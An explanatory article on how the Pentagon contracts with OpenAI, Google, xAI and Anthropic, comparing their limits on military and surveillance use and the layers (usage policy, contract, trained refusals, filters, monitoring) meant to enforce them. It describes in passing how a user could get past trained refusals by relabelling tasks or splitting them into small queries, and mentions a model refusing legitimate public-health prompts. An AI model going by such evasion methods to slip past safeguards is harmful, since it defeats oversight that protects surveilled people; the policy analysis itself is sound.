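# Permissive military and government AI policies and the race among frontier developers

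## What makes a developer permissive, and what is an AI race?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models nearly as capable. Four American ones matter most here: Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok). They differ in what they let soldiers, intelligence officers and officials do with their models. A permissive developer accepts more uses than its rivals, or keeps fewer means of preventing uses. A restrained developer refuses some lawful uses, or slows its own work, to its own disadvantage. These are differences of degree, since all four companies have taken contracts from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025).

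Those contracts put the four companies on an equal footing at the start. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced an award to each company with a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon may spend, not a sum it has paid. The companies were to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions, though it had earlier shown interest in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection.

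On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A contract term that grants this permission is called an any-lawful-use clause. Most developers agreed to some version of the clause, but Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep two limits on use.

### How a commercial model reaches a military user

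A developer can sell to the Pentagon directly, as in the July 2025 awards. It can also sell through a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, which hosts the model in its own data centres, or through an integrator, a firm that builds a finished product from other companies' parts. Palantir is the integrator that comes up most often. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit before the 2026 dispute. CDAO listed several more indirect routes in 2025, including an Army workspace powered by Ask Sage and a Pentagon data platform called Advana. A staff officer could therefore use a frontier model every day even if the officer's unit had never dealt with its developer. The developer may know little about the officer's work, even if it knows the integrator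 well.

The Pentagon now uses AI models for unclassified work mainly through GenAI.mil, a platform it opened in December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on the platform. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. Much of the work done on the platform is clerical, such as planning documents, policy, logistics and travel forms.

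Use has grown fast, though reported counts differ. In September 2026, James Mazol, a Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Mazol said roughly 80,000 people in the department used such tools at the start of the second Trump administration. A day after Harper's report, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two figures may measure different things, or Mazol's may have been out of date. On either count, more than half the department's workforce has tried the platform.

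Classified work runs on separate networks. The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level", a scale set out in the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the agency that runs the military's networks. Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, Level 4 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 5 adds national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. Breaking Defense describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. GenAI.mil's models are cleared for Level 5. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some mainly supply chips or data centres rather than models, and some had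 not yet settled the details of their contracts.

Secret data must stay on dedicated cloud infrastructure inside facilities approved for classified work, under a Pentagon rule in STIG Viewer's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2024). This makes oversight harder for a developer because its ordinary staff cannot see what users type there. To oversee that use, it needs employees with security clearances and a contract that gives them access.

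How much a developer can see also depends on where the model runs. In a cloud deployment, the model runs on servers in a data centre and users reach it over a network, so whoever runs the servers can check each request, update the checks and, in principle, switch the model off. In an edge deployment, a copy of the model runs on hardware near the user, for instance in a vehicle, ship or drone. That copy can keep working without a connection, and the developer may never learn what it did.

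### Four places where a limit can sit

To see how limits work, suppose an analyst in a defense office opens a file of phone locations that the office bought from a data broker, and asks a model to summarise where twelve named American citizens went last month. Nobody suspects any of them of a crime.

The developer's public usage policy lists what all customers are forbidden to do. A policy that bans surveillance of this kind forbids the request but doesn't change how the software works. The model will still produce the summary unless the analyst has read the policy and obeys it, or the developer finds out and steps in. Developers also make exceptions for particular customers. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research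 arm of the US Congress. According to the same briefing, the policy prohibited inciting violence and designing weapons, while news reports said Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Whether that operation broke the policy depends on what Claude did in it, which neither side has made public.

A contract binds the customer in a way that a web page may not. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the request is allowed if the law lets this office hold the file and use it this way, and the government's own lawyers decide that first. If the contract instead names domestic surveillance as a red line, meaning a use that the developer will not allow whatever the customer offers, the analyst has caused a breach. But somebody has to notice the breach, and the remedies (a complaint, a lawsuit or ending the contract) all come after the summary exists.

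Trained refusals take effect sooner, because developers train the model itself to decline certain kinds of request, and it may turn the analyst down when asked. But the model can respond only to the text it is given. The file may not mention that the twelve are citizens, and the analyst can call the task a logistics study or ask about one person at a time. The model may also refuse legitimate requests. A rescue team with a list of twelve missing hikers would type nearly the same words, and it would be entitled to an answer. A developer can also train a separate government version that refuses less.

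Filters and monitoring are systems that run alongside the model. A filter, often a smaller model called a classifier, screens the model's inputs and outputs. Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it could catch an analyst who had split the job into twelve harmless-looking questions. This layer is the best placed of the four to stop a determined user, but it is also the easiest to lose, because it needs the customer's consent to being monitored and a cloud deployment, or at least some channel back to the developer. Trained refusals, filters and monitoring together make up the safety stack.

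Because the layers are separate, one company can be strict in one and permissive in another. The clearest case is the contract described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which allows "all lawful purposes", subject to some stated limits, but leaves OpenAI full discretion over the safety stack. OpenAI also argues that other laboratories had reduced their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This is a competitor's account, and it names no laboratory and gives no evidence. The distinction is still useful, because a developer that forbids many uses but cannot see its customer's traffic may prevent less than one with a short list of forbidden uses and working filters.

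OpenAI's arrangement also leaves unresolved what happens if the contract permits every lawful use and the model refuses one. OpenAI says its safeguards stay. The customer has since gained leverage, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling models they have already deployed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. A developer could then detect misuse but be unable to disable the model, which is the most direct remedy.

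Some suppliers give up the safety stack entirely by publishing their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on private machines and retrain it to refuse less. The German broadcaster DW describes Reflection, one of the eight companies on the May list, as a maker of open-source AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called open source a new effort for the department. With such a model, the only limits on the analyst's request are the Pentagon's own.

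### What the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons requires

For weapons, the most important of those self-imposed limits is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It concerns weapons that, once a person has activated them, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban these weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explicitly states, although it is commonly believed to.

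The directive does require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting. A commander can satisfy the rule without controlling the weapon manually, by studying the situation and deciding to launch an autonomous weapon that then chooses its own targets.

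The procedural requirements are firmer. Weapons must pass realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request new instructions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Exemptions include supervised systems that defend a base or ship by shooting at incoming missiles or other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but Congress must now receive notice of any waiver.

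The directive does not cover cyber operations, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, a language model that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to a human planner is not a weapon system, so the directive would not cover it. Frontier models currently do work much closer to this than to operating autonomous weapons. As of April 2026, no frontier model was publicly known to be operating inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive also binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad, is not subject to it.

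The directive is also department policy, not a statute. The Pentagon can rewrite it as long as it tells the congressional defense committees within 30 days, and the June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite, Liang reports. Any developer whose contract takes its limits from Pentagon policy therefore needs to know which version of the policy applies.

Cloud-only deployment is a different kind of protection, and OpenAI relies on it heavily. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on local hardware ("at the edge"), which its contract does not provide. This argument is sensible, because one of the main military attractions of such weapons is that they could operate where an enemy has cut communications. Where communications still work, though, a model in a data centre could steer a weapon. Cloud-only deployment therefore makes this use impractical in many settings,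 and the contract has to prevent it in the others.

### What developers race for

Race dynamics are the ways fear of falling behind rivals changes how fast and how carefully developers act. Beliefs about rivals matter as much as the facts, since a company may cut a test short because it wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it. Developers compete for at least three things, and a developer can lose one without losing the others.

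Developers compete most visibly for customers. Placing a model on GenAI.mil makes it available to about three million people, who may get used to working with it. The revenue is harder to judge, because the July 2025 contract ceilings are a poor guide to actual spending and the Pentagon did not disclose what, if anything, it would pay under the classified agreements of May 2026.

A technical lead means having the most capable model or being first to a new ability. A customer can keep using a leading company's model despite a dispute with the company. Breaking Defense noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model for its cyber abilities after the administration had tried to ban the company from government work. Officials describe the race for a technical lead as one between countries as well as companies. Graham reported that in September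 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Influence on government is the chance to shape the rules and habits everyone will work under. When OpenAI signed its agreement, it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and it expected to join a planned working group of developers, cloud providers and defense officials. A company outside such a group can still lobby and testify, but it does not take part when officials work out what a clause means in practice.

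Two causal claims about this contest recur in the debate. One is that permissive rivals punish restraint. When a restrained developer refuses a use, a rival supplies it (substitution), so the use goes ahead and the developer that refused loses business and standing. Strictly, the customer does the punishing, and rivals make it easier. Michael said in May 2026 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the Pentagon had sought several, a remark plainly aimed at Anthropic. But large buyers like to have several suppliers anyway, and the Pentagon had chosen four in July 2025, before the quarrel. Substitution also takes time. ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil about six months after the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic.

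The other claim is that competition lowers safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer puts into making models safe and testing them. The reasoning is that testing delays a release, and the developer bears the whole loss from the delay while everyone shares the benefit of a safer model. Competition could also raise safety investment if customers prefer suppliers they can trust. OpenAI advertised its Pentagon agreement as having more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's, and said it had held back from classified work until its safeguards were ready. This is a kind of competition over safety, though an announcement takes far fewer resources than a month of testing. Either claim could hold without the other. A company might lose every contract it refuses and still test its models thoroughly, or it might win them all and cut its testing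 to keep up.

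## Which military and government uses does each developer accept?

No complete contract between the Pentagon and a frontier developer is public, so any comparison relies on evidence of very different quality. OpenAI has published several clauses of its agreement. Anthropic has not published its contract, but a federal judge described the company's limits on military customers as undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Reports of Google's terms rely on unnamed sources. The Information published the first report, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* repeat its account.

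Little is public about which uses xAI accepts, beyond an analyst's remark. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company’s AI tech* that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept "all lawful applications". Even less is public about the agreements of 1 May 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July that the Pentagon had disclosed only that eight companies' technology may serve "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

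| Developer | Uses it accepts | Limits it states | Means of enforcing them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (February 2026) | All lawful uses, reportedly | None known | Unknown | Press reports: The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Next Web |
| OpenAI (27 February, amended 2 March 2026) | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where other rules require human control; no intelligence agencies without a new agreement | Cloud-only deployment, its own safety stack, cleared staff, ending the contract | Clauses the company chose to publish: OpenAI |
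| Google (April 2026) | Any lawful government purpose, reportedly | A public statement against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight" | No veto, and safety settings that change at the government's request, reportedly | Unnamed sources: Axios, The Next Web |
| Anthropic (contract of July 2025 and military usage policy) | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection, among others | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only | Undisputed facts: US District Court for the Northern District of California |
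| The eight companies of 1 May 2026, which include OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner SpaceX | "Lawful operational use" | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Warren |
| Meta | All lawful applications, according to one analyst | Not known for the Pentagon | None once a customer has downloaded the model | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

According to LexBlog's summary, the Pentagon's January 2026 policy was that AI systems should carry no usage-policy limits beyond those in statute. Any further limit is one that a developer obtained, or says it obtained, through negotiation.

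### What OpenAI's clauses permit and forbid

The opening clause of OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. These qualifications add little, because the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements and the clause doesn't specify whose protocols apply.

A contract term that allows "lawful" uses also permits more than it seems to. The blogger inrearkansas points out in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* that a customer does not breach such a term by doing something only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, and even fewer about new technology, so the legality of a great many uses is arguable. A developer that suspected a breach would have to show that the use was plainly unlawful, probably without seeing the classified facts.

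OpenAI's public red line on weapons is unconditional: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the clause it published, however, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The obvious candidate is Directive 3000.09, but it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise without controlling the weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never requires human *control* at all. A court might reject that argument, since it would leave the ban with almost nothing to forbid. The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer to approve isn't directing anything independently. The clause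 also bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only those that existing rules reserve for a person.

OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the weapons directive's date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems, but not in the sentence about human control. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi saw a case for reading the contract as tied to that version of the directive, but was very confident that the surveillance paragraph was not tied to current policy. This matters because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive.

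The surveillance terms have changed most. In the first version, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed that any handling of private information would comply with the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA, which governs spying on communications for foreign intelligence) and Executive Order 12333 (the president's standing rules for intelligence agencies). They also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* pointed out that a promise to obey the law does not exclude domestic mass surveillance, because the government considers such surveillance legal in some cases. The phrase "private information" also did not stop the use of personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which drew on Axios' reporting.

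Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the contract. Under the amendment of 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. The Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data.

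The analyst who uses a broker's file of phone locations to ask where twelve named Americans went last month would breach the amended wording, because this is deliberate tracking with purchased data. The amendment is an improvement. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, said a limit on commercial data goes further than current law. Carson has an interest here because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

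Carson also looked for a way around the clause by playing an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. In the example, an analyst names nobody and asks which people in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March. The imaginary lawyer argues that this is neither tracking nor monitoring, because both imply continuing activity and this is a single query without a target. The lawyer adds that it isn't "surveillance" either, because in FISA that word refers to acquiring the contents of communications. The FISA argument seems weak, since the amendment expressly mentions commercial data, which would be pointless if using such data could never count. The argument about one-off queries is harder to answer because the published text doesn't define tracking, monitoring or surveillance.

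The word "intentionally" causes a different problem, and a former Pentagon official called it a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The concern is incidental collection, in which an agency targeting foreigners also gathers Americans' messages. The government considers this lawful because the Americans were not the targets. If a model sorts through the resulting data, the agency can say that it did not intentionally surveil any American. A lawyer cited in thezvi's post added that intent is harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. The clause would thus cover a programme aimed at Americans but might well miss one that surveilled them through carelessness.

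OpenAI and the Pentagon may have understood the word "lawful" differently. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggested that OpenAI and its customer might read the contract differently, and said only publishing the whole document could settle the matter.

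### OpenAI's case for enforcement by engineering

OpenAI answers these objections mainly by pointing to how it deploys its models. Its models stay in the cloud, it runs and updates the classifiers that screen their use, and its security-cleared staff work with the customer. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It could also end the contract if the government broke the terms.

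A lawyer may underrate this reply. A filter that recognises bulk queries about Americans' movements could stop the Tulsa search whatever anyone calls it, without proof of intent, and would work faster than any contractual definition.

But the filter helps only if OpenAI may use it against requests the Pentagon considers lawful. thezvi reported, partly from private sources, that both sides in the Anthropic talks cared so much about wording because of a belief that, under a bare any-lawful-use clause, a developer may not design its safety stack to refuse lawful requests unless the contract names an exception. thezvi did not vouch for this belief. If it is right, the March amendment matters mostly because it gives OpenAI grounds to block surveillance, while the weaker weapons clause gives it much less basis for refusing requests. OpenAI says it has full discretion anyway, but Altman reportedly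 told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, which is difficult to reconcile with that claim.

Cloud-only deployment seems to be the most dependable of OpenAI's limits because it does not rely on anyone's interpretation of a request, though it cannot rule out a remotely guided weapon.

### Google, xAI and the companies announced in May

The Next Web reports that the Pentagon's agreement with Google lets it use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", without the exclusions that Anthropic demanded. That wording comes from a single anonymous source, but Axios's own source confirmed that the agreement covers "all lawful use", so the general scope is fairly certain.

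According to The Information, the only original source for the claim, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Turner's statement carries some weight because it publicly criticises Turner's own employer, but it's unclear whether Turner had read the contract.

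Google told Axios that it remains committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That view does not bind the Pentagon, and "appropriate" is as flexible here as in Directive 3000.09. If the reports are correct, a Google filter might catch the Tulsa query just as OpenAI's would, and the Pentagon could then ask Google to relax the filter.

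Developers can have good reasons to adjust safety settings for a government customer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Restrained developers therefore loosen settings too, but Google's reported terms differ in who decides when to stop loosening them.

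The Next Web says only that xAI signed "without apparent restrictions", which may mean only that reporters found none. The work xAI seeks is better evidence of what it accepts. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 xAI was the only frontier developer bidding fully in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI offered only to turn voice commands into digital instructions and stayed out of drone control, weapon integration and target selection. Although a bid is not a contract, xAI was evidently willing to do work that OpenAI avoided.

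The agreements of 1 May may have changed the earlier terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had signed identical language, whether any had obtained wording that the Pentagon denied to Anthropic, and how xAI's February terms compared with the new ones. She also asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May. Without an answer, outsiders cannot be sure that the clauses OpenAI published are still in force. One unnamed signatory said that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*.

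Suppliers of open-weight models, such as Meta and Reflection, cannot monitor use once the Pentagon has downloaded a model, so their terms matter less. They can still forbid surveillance in a licence, but they would probably learn of a breach from a leak or a press report. Reflection is particularly hard to assess because, as Warren noted, it had not publicly released any model when the Pentagon chose it.

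### The contract files released in September

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of primary evidence, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The pages concern the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

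All four companies, Anthropic included, agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage", brief officials on their models, advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could share test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. One aim was to refine the companies' models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

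Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. The reference to autonomous systems is weaker evidence than it looks, since the term also covers unarmed drones and software agents. But the files do show that the companies helped shape how the military would use their models, so they could not plead ignorance of its purposes. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and argued for independent assessment.

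The files are also relevant to OpenAI's claim about cleared staff. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. Their stated job is to help government employees install and use the system. If they also supervise its use, the terms may be in a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted entirely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified-network contract, which could still include one.

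The most disputed phrase is "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, uses the phrase to describe the model the Pentagon wanted. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of that version. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "never agreed" to such language, had rejected it in a draft, and had signed a final agreement without it.

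The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The Pentagon then agreed with OpenAI that the government had released drafts by mistake.

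The page signed on 6 February is awkward for OpenAI, but it does not settle the question, because the two sides could have signed one text while still negotiating a different P00003. By both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse, so it evidently regarded trained refusals as something a customer could specify. Such a request can be innocent, since a bomb disposal officer needs answers that a consumer chatbot would withhold, but the phrase "minimal refusal rates" covers both that officer and the analyst with the broker's file.

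### How much Anthropic accepts

Anthropic has accepted many military and intelligence uses of Claude but refused two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for these customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In talks that began in late 2025, Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. This refusal led to a supply chain risk designation on which two courts have since disagreed, as C4ISRNet's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s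 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The judge called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. thezvi had earlier given a different account, in which classifiers could block requests and Anthropic's engineers could watch queries. The court's version is safer to rely on because both parties accepted it. It also supports OpenAI's claim that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. If OpenAI's description of its own system is accurate, it is better able to notice violations than Anthropic, although Anthropic's written prohibitions were firmer.

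The Iran war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, showed some of the military uses that Anthropic's limits allow. Despite Hegseth's ban, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude in the bombing campaign, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Intercept cites. Newsweek wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, the Palantir toolkit that included Claude, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

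One strike on the first day hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. It is unknown whether Claude had any part in choosing that target. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know, which is plausible given the court's finding that Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses its model. According to Newsweek, press accounts based on US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

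None of this necessarily crossed Anthropic's red lines. *Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing emails between Amodei and Michael, describes the ban as covering "fully autonomous weapons". A model can propose targets within that limit as long as a person decides whether to fire. Amodei said in June 2026 that a person does make the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). On that account, if Claude was used at Minab, the use would have been permitted despite its terrible result.

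Much then depends on how carefully the person decides. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. The group argued in a white paper quoted by Axios that without a few seconds to think, the operator may become a "rubber-stamping function". Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms on targeting are closer than the companies' public quarrel suggests, and neither Anthropic's red line, as the court describes it, nor OpenAI's published clause sets a minimum time or standard for the human decision.

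The Pentagon's technology chief confirmed that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

### Intelligence, policing and immigration

Anthropic's stated policy on intelligence work is the more permissive of the two. Amodei said in February that the company supports "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that Anthropic has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023. Late in the failed talks, thezvi reported, Anthropic offered to let the Pentagon use Claude on material it had gathered under FISA, provided Claude would not have to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans.

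OpenAI, by contrast, says its Pentagon agreement excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), unless the parties sign a new one. The company wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" this, separately from the contract language it quoted. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence analysis for the Iran war. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, so the exclusion does not look permanent. OpenAI also won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. The exclusion does not rule out this work because Cyber Command is a combatant command, not an intelligence agency, though the distinction is small in practice.

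OpenAI's published clause bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The act generally stops the armed forces from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. If a president lawfully sends troops into a city under the Insurrection Act, for example, the clause lets them use the model there. Anthropic's two red lines do not mention policing, but the one on mass surveillance would probably rule out a search through a whole city's movements. It would not rule out an investigation of one suspect.

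Immigration enforcement falls mostly outside these agreements because the agencies responsible belong to the Department of Homeland Security. Where the military assists those agencies, the published limits may not protect some immigrants. FISA defines individual "U.S. persons" as citizens and lawful permanent residents, so OpenAI's surveillance clause would probably not protect people on student visas or people without legal status. Anthropic's ban refers to "Americans", and nothing in the court's account extends it to either group.

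## Why did Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms, and what followed?

Anthropic refused to drop two limits that the Pentagon opposed, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare. They also disagreed over whether a supplier may insist on any limit stricter than the law.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and military officers have to obey them, while nobody elected Dario Amodei. Hegseth wrote in a post on 27 February that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

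There is also a practical argument against letting a supplier set limits. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, told a court that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to a red line. An officer with four minutes to respond to a missile launch cannot spend three of them calling a supplier. Limits also cause uncertainty, because somebody has to decide whether a particular task counts as mass surveillance. An officer who works with several companies' models would have to learn each company's rules. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping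 control over lawful military uses.

Refusing to sell is not a veto, because a buyer who wants more than a contract offers can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The proposed phone call was a way of relaxing that policy. Anthropic also could not have exercised a veto, because it could neither see nor block the Pentagon's prompts. The argument from elections shows that the government may do whatever the law allows, but not that a company must help with all of it. The Pentagon's position would be stronger if no other supplier were good enough, because one company's refusal would then determine what the military could do.

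Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. On surveillance, Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and for millions of people. When Congress left these purchases legal, most people were still protected because sifting the records took so much work.

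An obvious objection is that a company has no mandate to fill gaps in the law. Amodei noted that members of both parties have objected to these purchases. Congress still has not banned them, and that may be a democratic decision, even if a bad one. Anthropic can answer that it was making a rule only for its own product. That is fair as long as the government can get a similar model elsewhere, but then Anthropic's refusal does little to protect Americans from surveillance.

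Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making those systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

The Pentagon could object that its directive on autonomous weapons already requires realistic testing, so an unreliable model should fail and there is no reason to ban one that passes. But a developer may know of failures that the Pentagon's tests would miss, and the deputy secretary can waive the review. Still, Anthropic's argument about weapons will weaken as models improve, while its argument about surveillance will strengthen because better models are better at surveillance.

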